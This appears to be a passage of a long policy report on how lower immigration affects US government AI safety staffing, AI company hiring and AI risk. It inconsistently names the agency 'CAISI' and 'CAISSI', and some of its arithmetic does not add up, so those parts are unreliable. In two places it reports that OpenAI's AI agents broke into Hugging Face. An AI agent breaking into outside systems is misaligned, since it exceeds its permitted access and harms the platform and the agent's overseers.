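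Job insecurity, as well as pay, can deter researchers from government posts. In a vacancy notice for security researchers, NIST warned that recruits might have to serve a one-year trial period, after which their employment would end unless the agency certified in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". The post was temporary, though NIST could extend it for up to four years. These terms give a researcher reason to prefer a company's offer, particularly after the dismissals of 2025.

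The same notice cited a "severe shortage of candidates". That phrase is part of the legal test for a faster hiring procedure, so it is weak evidence about how many people applied. By 30 September 2026, CAISSI's careers page listed all six teams as "not hiring at this time". The loan covered only 2025 and 2026. Without it, a repeat of the $10 million appropriation would pay for about 22 people.

### Departures at CAISSI

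CAISI lost its leaders for political reasons. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a *Washington Post* report that officials had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall, who replaced Burns, resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director became acting head.

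Burns's removal could deprive CAISSI of more candidates than any visa rule if other former Anthropic employees conclude that they are unwelcome. Excluding Anthropic's people would rule out about a ninth of safety researchers in the United States, including citizens, based on the September 2025 head count.

In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). CAISSI would lose almost a tenth of its staff of about 33, though the three officials would remain in government.

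The table lists the American losses and shortfalls that can be counted. Some of them overlap.

| Loss or shortfall | Size | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| NIST staff facing dismissal, February 2025 | Up to 497 people, in all fields | Dismissals, planned at that date |
| Posts in NIST's laboratory programmes, 2025 to 2026 | 225 | Budget and staffing decisions |
| CISA staff since January 2025 | Nearly 1,000 people | Dismissals and resignations |
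| CAISSI directors, 2026 | 2 people | Removal by the White House, resignation |
| Senior CAISSI officials, October 2026 | 3 people | Planned move to the White House |
| CAISSI posts without funding, by IFP's estimate of its needs | About 150 | Budget |

Migration caused none of these. It could still have reduced the number of good applicants for the remaining posts, but CAISSI's published vacancies show no sign of this, and a body that isn't hiring can't now be losing applicants because of migration.

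### The British and European bodies

The UK AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. If CAISI has about 33 people, the UK institute has more than 100. The count of 50 in the safety research figures is lower, probably because it covers only some of the institute's work. The difference in resources shows in OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on recent models, which, as Transformer points out, list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI.

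In 2025 the Institute advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, or roughly $190,000, which is close to NIST's maximum, so salaries don't explain why it is so much larger. Its nationality rules are looser. The British civil service can employ Irish and many Commonwealth citizens, as well as some Europeans settled in Britain, and the Institute has encouraged people of other nationalities to apply too. The main obstacle for newcomers is security clearance, which usually requires several years of residence in Britain.

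Meera, the invented engineer from Bangalore, could therefore apply for a government AI job in London as a Commonwealth citizen, if she had permission to work there and could get clearance, but she couldn't apply to CAISI. If American visa rules push more people like her towards Britain, the Institute will have more candidates, including some Americans who would rather not work for their own government.

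The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission planned about 140 posts when it set up the Office in 2024, and reported more than 125 staff the following year. Those staff include lawyers, economists and assistants, so the number who can test a model is much smaller. Technical specialists usually join as contract agents, starting at roughly €4,000 to €5,500 a month before allowances. That is much less than London pays, although EU staff pay an EU tax on their salaries instead of national income tax.

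Contract agents must normally be citizens of an EU country, though the Commission can make exceptions. This rule is about as strict as the American one, but citizens of 27 countries qualify. Employers in Barnes's survey of safety organisations still had trouble finding European citizens who knew the field. Fewer moves from Europe to the United States should help the Office a little, because more Europeans with the right skills will be living nearby, but pay may keep many of them from applying.

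### Think tanks and policy fellowships

A fall in arrivals affects think tanks much sooner than agencies, because think tanks can employ foreigners. CSET is exempt from the H-1B lottery because it belongs to Georgetown University. Most federal agencies would have to wait more than a decade to hire a Canadian analyst, but at CSET she can brief congressional staff within weeks of arriving, so government loses an adviser immediately if she can't come.

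The proposed fee on Optional Practical Training would affect policy organisations more than AI companies. A $70,000 charge is nearly a year's pay for a junior analyst on $80,000, but less than a fifth of the salary of an engineer on $400,000. The university would owe the money, and might pass the cost on to the graduate or stop recommending people for lower-paid jobs. Graduates in subjects such as law and political science also need an H-1B sooner, because they can't get the extension open to scientists and engineers.

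Fellowships differ by where they place people:

- **Horizon** places fellows in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. An agency will usually insist on citizenship, while a think tank can accept anyone with permission to work.
- **TechCongress** sends technologists to work for members of Congress and committees. It pays the fellows itself, so the ban on paying noncitizens with public money isn't the main obstacle, but a foreigner still needs a visa that permits the work.
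- **GovAI**, the Centre for the Governance of AI, is a research organisation in London that runs fellowships of about three months. It accepts people from many countries, and those who work in London need no American visa.

A smaller inflow would barely change the number of Horizon fellows in federal agencies, but it could reduce the number of foreign applicants for think tank placements. Fellowship programmes like Horizon take a few dozen people a year at most and receive far more applications, so they should be able to fill their places with citizens. But they would lose foreign applicants who know things Americans often don't, such as how Chinese ministries or European regulators work.

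### The lost-hire estimate for CAISSI

The lost-hire estimate for CAISSI's own staff is close to zero, even if Congress funds the 34 additional posts for 2027 and NIST fills them all with new recruits. CAISSI employs only citizens, so the share of recruits who would have to immigrate is close to 0%. That keeps the estimate near zero regardless of the other two values, the share blocked and the share not replaced or employed abroad.

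CAISSI would be short of 0.4 guest researchers a year, or two every five years, if it wanted ten a year, 40% had to come from abroad, visa problems stopped 25% of those, and it couldn't replace 40% of the people it lost. The three percentages come from the estimate for safety research as a whole and may not suit a government body, where security checks could block more people than visas do. The figure of ten doesn't come from that estimate, and CAISSI may not want that many guests.

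For the late 2030s and after, the calculation should use the share of recruits who would be naturalised citizens, instead of the share who would have to immigrate. If that share is 25%, and arrivals stay a quarter below their earlier level long enough to reduce the number of naturalised citizens by a quarter too, the 34 posts would lose about two candidates (34 × 25% × 25%). If CAISI couldn't replace 40% of those, it would have 0.85 fewer recruits, or about one fewer for every 40 posts.

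Several of these inputs are unknown. CAISSI doesn't publish how many guest researchers it has or their nationalities, and the share of its staff born abroad is also unknown. Its future hiring depends on Congress, so even the first value could be 34 or zero. NIST could fill the most important gap by publishing, for each vacancy, how many qualified citizens applied and how many turned down an offer. If most of them refused because of pay, tighter competition for citizens would be a growing problem for CAISSI long before the number of naturalised applicants fell.

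## What a smaller inflow does to company hiring

The richest AI companies can cope with fewer arrivals by hiring one another's staff, paying whatever a visa costs or employing people in other countries. Smaller companies can do much less of this, so they are likely to bear most of the loss. Early-career programmers are the exception to the general shortage, because employers now want fewer of them wherever they come from.

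### How far companies depend on people from abroad

When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, it named 11 new researchers. All 11 were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to The Star. Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI* (2025) describes a list of 44 team members, half of them from China and three quarters first-generation immigrants. An anonymous employee leaked the list through social media, and nobody has verified it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't appear to publish comparable figures.

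The best systematic evidence uses older data. *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent* (Fry and Glennon, 2025) followed 1,757 people who earned AI doctorates at 20 leading American universities between 2014 and 2018. It classed the 52% whose first degree was from abroad as immigrants. Among graduates from China, India and other developing Asian countries, 51% took their first job at a top AI employer, compared with 38% of other immigrants and 26% of Americans. Immigrants therefore made up about two thirds of the graduates these employers hired. The list of top employers includes Disney and Wells Fargo as well as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, but leaves out OpenAI, which was still small.

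Most of these people came to the United States as students, years before a company hired them. Fry and Glennon note that nearly all of Meta's 11 also had American doctorates. Companies that recruit this way depend on researchers already in the country, so a fall in student arrivals affects their hiring only years later.

Immigrants also start many AI companies. The Institute for Progress's *Immigrant founders are making the United States the global leader in AI* (2025) found that 25 of the 42 American companies on Forbes' list of top AI start-ups (60%), including OpenAI and Anthropic, had at least one immigrant founder. The immigrant share of founders is probably much lower. If each company had three founders and a quarter of all founders were immigrants, about 58% of companies would have at least one immigrant founder.

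### How many visa petitions they file

Company totals are easiest to find for the H-1B. The table's figures on approvals for new employment come from the National Foundation for American Policy's *H-1B Petitions and Denial Rates in FY 2025* (2025). The foundation argues for a higher visa cap, but took its numbers from USCIS. The last column shows the change in certified wage declarations, which Business Insider counted and Business Today (2026) reports.

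| | Approvals, fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Wage declarations, January–March 2025 to January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 4,052 | 3,871 | 4,644 | Down 30% |
| Meta | 735 | 920 | 1,555 | Down 3% |
| Microsoft | 987 | 1,264 | 1,394 | Down 20% |
| Google | 1,267 | 1,058 | 1,050 | Down 64% |
| Apple | 707 | 864 | 823 | Small fall |
| Nvidia | 291 | 376 | 563 | Up 19%, from 641 to 765 |
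| OpenAI | – | – | Under 303 | Up from 20 to 63 |
| Anthropic | – | – | Under 303 | Up from 10 to 59 |

H-1B approvals at the first six companies rose by a fifth in fiscal 2025, the year to September 2025, even though Zeki's figure for net flow fell by 80% over roughly the same period. Both figures can be right, since many new H-1B workers are already in the country on student visas. The six companies also gained at other employers' expense, because the cap is fixed. Approvals at the seven largest Indian outsourcing companies fell by 37% in the first year after USCIS ended the advantage of multiple registrations.

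The National Foundation for American Policy's *AI and H-1B Visas* (2026) reports that more than 80% of the new positions certified for Amazon, Meta, Google, Microsoft and Apple were in occupations "connected to artificial intelligence". But software developers alone accounted for 60%, and many of them never train a model, so not all of these jobs involve AI.

Larger totals in the press usually include renewals. The Star reports about 6,300 H-1B approvals for Meta in 2025, which matches the sum of 1,555 for new employment and 4,740 for "continuing" employment, mostly for people who already worked there.

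H-1B filings by AI laboratories and older technology companies diverged sharply in early 2026. *OpenAI and Nvidia CEOs didn't flinch at Trump's $100,000 H-1B visa fee* (Munis, 2026) attributes the split to the fee, which is trivial for a laboratory hiring a few hundred elite researchers but expensive for a company that sponsors thousands of people. The fee is probably part of the explanation, but Google was also laying off staff, and OpenAI and Anthropic were growing so fast that their filings would have risen anyway.

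Wage declarations are also a poor measure of arrivals, because they cover promotions and transfers as well as new staff, and one declaration can cover several positions. Business Insider's comparison left out the busiest quarter. The Department of Labor's *LCA (H-1B, H-1B1, and E-3) Temporary Specialty Occupations Program* (2026) shows that employers filed 54% of the declarations for the first nine months of fiscal 2026 between April and June, after the lottery. Total filings over the nine months were down 8.8%.

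Green card petitions are harder to attribute to companies. The Department of Labor publishes employers' applications for the labour-market test. But the people AI laboratories most want can often petition for themselves, so they may not appear under any employer's name. Layoffs make the test harder to pass, and Google and Amazon paused new applications in 2023 after large job cuts.

### Higher pay and hiring from rivals

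Employers who can't bring in a researcher from abroad can try to hire one from a competitor. Meta hired from competitors on a large scale in 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that Meta signed four OpenAI researchers on a single Friday in June, including Jiahui Yu, who had led OpenAI's perception team. Palazzolo and Huang, in *What Zuckerberg's New AI Team is Good At*, expected Meta's 14 new researchers and two new executives to cost it hundreds of millions of dollars, or tens of millions each. OpenAI lost the most people, followed by Google, according to Semafor. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hinted to staff that the company was reconsidering its pay.

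The smaller inflow can't have caused much of this competition, and pay would have risen sharply even if migration had not changed. The American net gain of AI workers fell by about 1,250 people in 2025, or 0.6% of the AI authors and inventors in the country. Private investment in American AI companies rose by 160% in the same year, to $286 billion, according to Stanford HAI.

Visa rules make hiring from rivals more attractive. Someone who already holds an H-1B can change companies without entering the lottery. The National Foundation for American Policy found that 68,167 people had approval to do so in fiscal 2025, 37% of all H-1B workers starting with a new employer. An immigration lawyer quoted in *Trump's $100K H‑1B Fee Was Meant to Slow Foreign Tech Hiring* (Bodley, 2026) had no clients who had paid the $100,000 fee, because they were hiring through transfers and other exempt routes instead.

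The Star reports that Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, left Anthropic for Google partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a security threat. A company that depends on Chinese researchers can lose them over its political statements even if it pays well and handles their visas.

Buying a small company, or hiring its best people, brings in a whole team at once. In July 2025 Google hired key staff from Windsurf, which made AI coding tools, and agreed to pay $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to some of its technology. Another start-up, Cognition, then bought what remained of Windsurf. A company that buys another outright can usually take over its H-1B workers without new petitions. If it hires the staff without buying the company, as Google did, it must file a transfer for each H-1B worker.

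Transfers and deals of this kind move researchers between American employers without increasing the total number. Higher pay can bring in some new people, such as physicists or financial analysts who can do AI work, but it can't quickly produce experienced AI researchers.

### Moving the job abroad

A company can also hire the person it wants and have her work from the country where she already lives. The main evidence on how often this happens comes from Glennon (2020), *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, which links visa records to data on American multinationals and their foreign affiliates and uses two research designs.

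NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020) compares companies before and after 2004, when the yearly H-1B cap fell from 195,000 to 65,000. Companies that had relied heavily on H-1B workers increased employment at their foreign affiliates by 27% more than companies that had relied on them less. However, companies with many H-1B workers might have expanded in India at that time anyway, which weakens the comparison.

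Glennon's second design deals with much of that problem. In 2007 and 2008 the government allocated H-1Bs by lottery, so chance helped to decide which companies got fewer visas than they had applied for. For every rejection, the average multinational hired 0.4 people abroad, mainly in China, India and Canada, while the most globalised companies hired 0.9. Jobs in research and development were the most affected.

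These results bear on the least certain value in the lost-hire estimate, the share of blocked hires whom employers neither replace nor employ abroad. Suppose a company needs 1,000 hires, 20% of them would have to immigrate, and visa problems block a quarter of those, or 50 people:

| | Hired abroad per blocked hire | Hires lost, before any replacement at home |
|---|---|---|
| Highly globalised company | 0.9 | 5 |
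| Average multinational | 0.4 | 30 |
| Company that can't hire abroad | 0 | 50 |

Google is clearly in the first group, and a start-up with one office in San Francisco is in the last. Glennon's data come from a time when H-1B workers were mostly programmers and engineers, and remote work was harder. A team training a new model may be harder to split between countries, because its work is secret and its members need to talk constantly.

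Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is much weaker. OpenAI announced an office in New Delhi in August 2025, and Anthropic announced one in Bengaluru that October, a few weeks after the H-1B fee took effect. But India is one of the largest markets for both companies, so they had good reason to open offices there whatever the visa rules. OpenAI announced its Zurich office in December 2024, before the new restrictions, to hire three researchers from Google DeepMind, all of whom Meta hired the following year.

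Stanford HAI also lists large investments in India, including $17.5 billion from Microsoft for AI infrastructure and more than $35 billion from Amazon, but spending on data centres and logistics is poor evidence of where researchers work. Counting each laboratory's research vacancies by city, before and after September 2025, would be a much better test of whether jobs have moved.

### Concentration among the largest companies

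If only large companies can easily get round a shortage, their share of AI staff should grow. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured that share from 2010 to 2022. It used career histories from Revelio Labs and searched job titles and descriptions for 213 AI-related terms. It counted a move when somebody left an AI job at one listed company for a job at another in the same region (the United States, Europe or Southeast Asia).

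The share of recruits who went to the top tenth of hiring companies rose from 55.8% in 2010 to 73.0% in 2022. The Gini coefficient also rose, from 0.602 to 0.785. It is 0 when every company gets the same number of recruits and close to 1 when one company gets almost all of them.

Both figures were still lower than for other jobs, where the top tenth took about 83% of recruits and the Gini coefficient was near 0.885, so as they rose, AI hiring became more like ordinary hiring. Growth alone may also explain some of the rise. When AI jobs were rare, many companies made only one or two such hires a year, so the gaps between them could not be very large.

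An early lead helped companies only slightly. In the United States, a company that had already hired twice as many AI workers as another could expect to hire about 2.06 times as many next, compared with 1.95 times for other jobs. On average, only 72.6% of the companies at the centre of the American AI hiring network were still there a year later, compared with 90.5% for other jobs.

Li and colleagues stopped at 2022 because later moves are less complete in the data, so they missed the competition for researchers that followed ChatGPT. They also included only listed companies, which leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic as well as universities and nonprofits. Since they counted moves within each region, their results can't show whether lower immigration increases concentration.

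Other evidence suggests that visa rules favour large or well-funded employers. Foreign graduates have a limited time to find a visa sponsor, and Fry and Glennon's interviews show how this steers them towards large companies. One student called it "much riskier to go the postdoc route", and an adviser said that several former students had joined large firms that could handle their visas. Bodley found that the H-1B fee had widened the gap between the best-funded start-ups and the rest.

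Small employers are the most exposed. The National Foundation for American Policy counted 28,277 employers with approval for at least one new H-1B worker in fiscal 2025, and 61% of them had exactly one. At a company with eight employees, that person may be the only machine learning specialist. A Richmond Federal Reserve study of 2020 to 2023, cited by Munis, found that companies that won in the H-1B lottery increased their staff and revenue and were more likely to survive. Carmakers, hospitals and banks also stand to lose. In Li and colleagues' American data for 2022, AI workers in every sector moved to technology companies more often than other workers did.

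### Junior jobs and American graduates

There is a shortage of experienced researchers but a surplus of young programmers. Stanford HAI reports that by September 2025 the number of American software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its 2022 peak, while the number of older developers kept growing. Its summary measures the fall from 2024, but the chart and main text support 2022.

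AI is a likely cause but not the only one. Within the same companies, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 16% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed. That gap began to widen only in mid-2024, two years after employment of young developers peaked. Another study that Stanford HAI summarises found that prospects in exposed occupations began to worsen in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

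Demand for AI skills has held up much better. According to The State of AI (2026), AI roles rose from 11% of American technology vacancies in mid-2022 to 31% in June 2026, while other technology vacancies fell by 60%. If both figures cover the same period, the number of AI vacancies grew by about 45% while the total roughly halved. Some of that growth comes from employers adding AI terms to old job descriptions. As an example of how far relabelling can go, the same article cites the property company CBRE, which counted 426,000 more AI-skilled workers in the United States and Canada over two years, a 131% increase, when the whole American technology workforce had gained only about 173,000 jobs.

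American universities can supply plenty of junior staff. Between 2015 and 2022, the number of bachelor's degrees relevant to AI software grew by 8.2% a year, according to the Council of Economic Advisers, and few of those degrees go to non-citizens. Doctorates grew by 2.9% a year, while vacancies for AI software jobs grew by 31.7%. An employer who can't get a visa for a new graduate from abroad can therefore usually find an American one, but will have far more trouble replacing someone with a doctorate and five years' experience.

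Training more Americans to doctoral level would help, but perhaps less than the number of extra graduates would imply. In Fry and Glennon's data, 51 of every 100 graduates from developing Asian countries joined top AI employers, compared with 26 of every 100 Americans, because more Americans stayed in universities. Replacing the Asian graduates with the same number of Americans would have about halved the number of recruits. Industry pay has risen so much since 2018 that more Americans may now choose company jobs.

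### Whether AI agents reduce the demand for researchers

AI agents can already do some of the work of junior researchers, as the alignment experiments showed, and they can handle increasingly long tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR estimated the length of software tasks that models could complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. The best model managed about one hour in March 2025, and the length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace it would reach about 300 hours, or nearly two months of full-time work, by early 2030.

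The evidence on hiring covers ordinary staff, not researchers. Stanford HAI summarises a study of 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms, in which AI appeared to replace junior staff, mainly through slower hiring, but not senior staff. If research teams follow the same pattern, AI agents will do little to ease the shortage of experienced people.

Research teams may not follow it, however, because better agents could raise or lower demand for researchers. If the supply of chips limits a laboratory's progress, an agent that wastes fewer of them on bad experiments makes the people who used to choose experiments less valuable. But agents also make each researcher more productive, which may lead a laboratory racing its rivals to want more of them. People still have to decide which problems matter and check results that no test can score. OpenAI and Anthropic were still increasing their visa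 filings in early 2026, but that was before the latest models were released.

AI agents matter most for the delayed part of the loss. Students who did not come in 2025 would have finished their doctorates in about 2030. If agents keep improving at close to the present rate, companies may by then need far fewer new researchers than they do today, and the missing graduates would be a much smaller loss than an estimate based on current salaries would suggest.

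## Whether fewer arrivals make AI development safer or more dangerous

Fewer arrivals probably change the danger from AI very little, unless the people who stay away join less careful developers instead. This matters most for Chinese researchers, because China has companies that can build advanced models. Even then, people who worry about AI disagree over whether a larger American lead would improve safety.

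### A lead as time for caution

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a clear version of the case for a lead in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk. If American developers were two years ahead of China, he said, they might spend six months of that time making their systems safe and still be in front. If the two countries were level, neither could afford to wait. *Strategic High Skill Immigration*, an essay first published in 2017, applies similar reasoning to visas. The argument has four steps:

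1. Talented researchers who can move freely gather in the leading country.
2. Their work lengthens its lead.
3. Developers there spend part of the lead on safety instead of racing.
4. The extra care prevents accidents or misuse.

Many people support easier visas because they want the United States to be strong. The Institute for Progress' *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) calls foreign talent "necessary for US AI dominance". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also recommend attracting AI scientists to keep the country competitive. But they think a very long lead would be dangerous, because they expect countries to sabotage any rival's project that threatens to leave them far behind, for example by cyberattacks on data centres. If they are right, China might sabotage a US project that was two years ahead before anyone could spend six months of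 that lead on safety.

Immigration is also an awkward way to lengthen the American lead over China, because it speeds up American AI development. Amodei preferred controls on chip exports, which hold China back without speeding up American companies, and he conceded that acceleration leaves less time to be careful. Recruiting a researcher from China holds China back somewhat as well as speeding up the United States, but recruiting one from India only speeds up the United States. The AI Index figures hardly cover China.

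The third step is the weakest. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that Chinese models were about six months behind the leading American ones (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). If American companies used a quarter of that lead for safety, as in Amodei's example, they would have about six weeks for it.

OpenAI paused some work twice in 2026. It first paused training after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In August it paused some model work after finding that its next model, Astra, might pose critical cybersecurity risks (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Two weeks later it announced that it would soon release Astra broadly, but would at first limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as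 Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Both pauses followed specific security concerns, so they don't show that a longer lead over China would have led to more pauses.

Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped the promise in February 2026. One executive said a unilateral commitment made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In August Anthropic had no plan to release a stronger model, called Model 2, but its staff were using it heavily for coding and generating data (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Withholding a model from customers therefore doesn't necessarily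 slow development.

Anthropic's closest competitors are also American, so a longer national lead would not have removed the pressure the company described. For example, Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models in a dispute over safety limits, and that within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

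Amodei pointed out that one law can bind all the Western companies, while nothing comparable binds the United States and China. A lead over China could therefore give American companies time to be cautious if the government made them all slow down together. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of a model, after forcing Anthropic to suspend access to two others. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, objected that the country was in a race and would depart from its strategy "at our peril". Sacks treated the race as a reason not to slow down even though the United States was already ahead.

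In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) ask whether immigration could help gather AI talent in the United States, but they consider racing for an American advantage "highly dangerous". They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development.

### Slowing the leading laboratories

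Most AI researchers who move to the United States work on capabilities, meaning they make AI systems more powerful or useful. American safety organisations employ about one person for every 625 AI authors and inventors in the country. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might therefore welcome fewer arrivals. *Immigration policy that could slow AI*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, suggests changing the H-1B visa to exclude some kinds of AI work.

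The visa restrictions so far are poorly suited to slowing advanced AI development, because they burden small employers more than the leading laboratories. If a fee drives a researcher from a start-up to a leading laboratory that can pay it, the most advanced work may speed up. A ban on AI work would avoid this problem, but an official would have to decide what counts as AI. One forum commenter pointed out that economists run regressions almost every day, and that even a simple regression can be called machine learning.

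Researchers who don't move to the United States may also do the same work elsewhere. Another objection on the forum cites Glennon's finding that multinationals hire abroad when they can't get visas for workers. *High-skilled immigration and international students are good for the U.S.*, a commentary published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that researchers would achieve less outside American technology hubs, where talented people gather. It presents this as a reason to admit them, though for someone who wants AI to advance more slowly, the same argument is a reason to keep them out.

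The effect on safety is harder to judge when a researcher joins a Chinese company instead of an American one. If the Chinese company is six months behind, the most advanced work slows slightly, but the gap between the countries narrows. One forum commenter tried to avoid this trade-off by proposing to send Chinese researchers to countries with smaller AI industries, such as Canada, Switzerland or Singapore. But few countries were suitable, and some of the migrants would otherwise have gone to the United States. The commenter concluded that whether the idea was good depended partly on whether the speed of AI development mattered more than the gap between China and the West.

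The rival could also be less careful. Lohn thinks Chinese companies are competing mainly to spread cheap, freely available models, and American companies to build the most capable ones. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that once a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can take them back. Improving an open Chinese model could therefore help terrorists more than improving a closed American one. But new dangers tend to appear first in the most capable models, and OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face shows that American developers aren't reliably careful either.

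### Expertise outside the United States

Researchers who stay at home could help their own governments understand and regulate AI. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that emigration weakens the ability of countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America to develop AI, and that a few rich countries and companies dominate AI rulemaking. Governments in these regions need such expertise. About 13 African countries had AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025, but Okolo and Raji find that a Nigerian AI bill lacks the technical specifications to put its ethical principles into practice.

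AI researchers who stay in their own country may not go to work for its government. Okolo and Raji say that organisations in poorer countries already struggle to match the pay and resources of large technology companies. An engineer who stays in Lagos or Bangalore may work for one of those companies' local offices instead. Regulators would gain more if they had the money to hire her. Britain's AI Security Institute can pay well and recruit some foreigners, so it could benefit sooner than most public bodies.

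Spreading researchers out could also make AI harder to control, because more countries might have advanced developers. Regulating even two companies in different countries requires their governments to agree, whereas a single law can cover ten companies in California. The White House restrained OpenAI and Anthropic in June without negotiating with another country. Barnett and Scher likewise expect a slowdown within the United States to be simpler with fewer developers to coordinate.

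Spreading researchers across more countries probably does little good or harm for now, because an advanced developer also needs data centres and a great deal of money. Okolo and Raji cite a forecast that training a leading model will cost $1 billion by 2027, and they report that the United States has almost half the world's data centres. A few hundred more researchers in Canada or India would not be enough to create another OpenAI, although they could help a regulator with a staff of 30. China is different because it already has companies that develop advanced AI.

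*Strategic High Skill Immigration* acknowledges that concentrating most of the world's talent in one country carries its own risk, because a dictator who took over that country might be able to build a lasting totalitarian world government. Having experts in several countries would give some protection against that.

### Theft and pressure on foreign staff

The fourth argument is that keeping out foreign employees would prevent some thefts of secrets, because they may have ties to a rival government and a few may steal for it. In the clearest AI case, a jury convicted a Chinese engineer at Google of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets in January 2026.

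Evidence of coercion is thinner. Lohn says China has used both rewards and threats to bring AI researchers home. His example of a threat is Operation Fox Hunt, a Chinese campaign to force people abroad to return, but he doesn't name any AI researcher it targeted. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which officials press a researcher for secrets during a visit home and don't let her leave until she talks. Companies still have good reason to prepare for such a case.

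The added risk from each foreign employee depends on what limits the spying. If every employee from a rival country has the same small chance of passing on secrets, halving their number halves the thefts. If the limit is how many informants an intelligence service can handle, halving their number may make no difference, because the service would still have plenty of people to approach.

China also has ways to get American technology that don't require a spy inside a company. Lohn lists hacking, smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all accused Chinese developers of distillation.

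Nationality is a poor guide to who will steal secrets. *Strategic High Skill Immigration* lists Klaus Fuchs among the physicists who chose to work for the United States because they didn't want the Nazis to get the atomic bomb, but Fuchs was also a Soviet spy. He was born in Germany but had become a British citizen and came with the British team, so a rule against citizens of hostile countries would have let him in. Theodore Hall, who also passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, was born in New York.

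Suspicion can also drive away the people a country most needs. The essay's best example is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese scientist who helped found American rocketry. In 1950 the US government accused him of being a communist, revoked his security clearance and restricted his movements for five years. He returned to China in 1955 and led the development of its ballistic missiles. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* argues that American policies against China are now pushing leading Chinese AI researchers to stay in China.

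Screening by nationality would badly disrupt AI companies. Hendrycks and colleagues report that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies. Removing them all would send many to work abroad and leave the companies still vulnerable to hackers. They instead recommend better background checks and giving staff access to a model's weights only if they need it. American export law already allows a more targeted approach, since it treats showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export to her country. The government could therefore require a licence for the most sensitive work without refusing anyone a visa, though the rule exempts green card holders.

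### An example with 1,000 missing researchers

Suppose a visa rule keeps 1,000 AI researchers out of the United States. This example uses invented weights. Each capabilities researcher would have added one point of danger a year at a fairly careful American company, and each safety researcher would have removed 50. A capabilities researcher at a less careful company adds two points. Suppose also that safety researchers who can't come leave the field. A negative number in the table means that the rule makes AI safer.

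| What the capabilities researchers do instead | 1% would have worked on safety | 5% would have worked on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Leave AI | −490 | +1,550 |
| Join an equally careful company abroad | +500 | +2,500 |
| Join a less careful company abroad | +1,490 | +3,450 |

In the first case, the world loses 990 capabilities researchers, which removes 990 points of danger, and ten safety researchers, which adds 500, so danger falls by 490 points. If about a quarter of the capabilities researchers joined a less careful company instead of leaving AI, that reduction would disappear.

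The 1% column is closer to reality, because the estimated loss of safety hires is less than 1% of the fall in net migration in 2025. The result therefore depends mainly on where the other researchers go. Few are likely to leave AI, since their skills are in demand in many countries. Most of those in the AI Index series probably stay in places such as India, Canada and Europe, often working for the same kinds of company, which fits the middle row.

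Even the 500 points in that row are probably an overestimate, because some of the safety researchers would find similar work in London or do it remotely. If all ten did, and the capabilities researchers achieved 10% less outside American hubs, the rule would make AI safer by 99 points. So the rule has a small effect, which could make AI safer or more dangerous. The bottom row may be more accurate for Chinese researchers, but only if Chinese developers are less careful.

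The H-1B lottery turns away applicants at random, which could provide better evidence on where people go. Researchers with access to the records could track those who lost and count how many went on to work in AI safety, for an American company abroad, or for a Chinese company.
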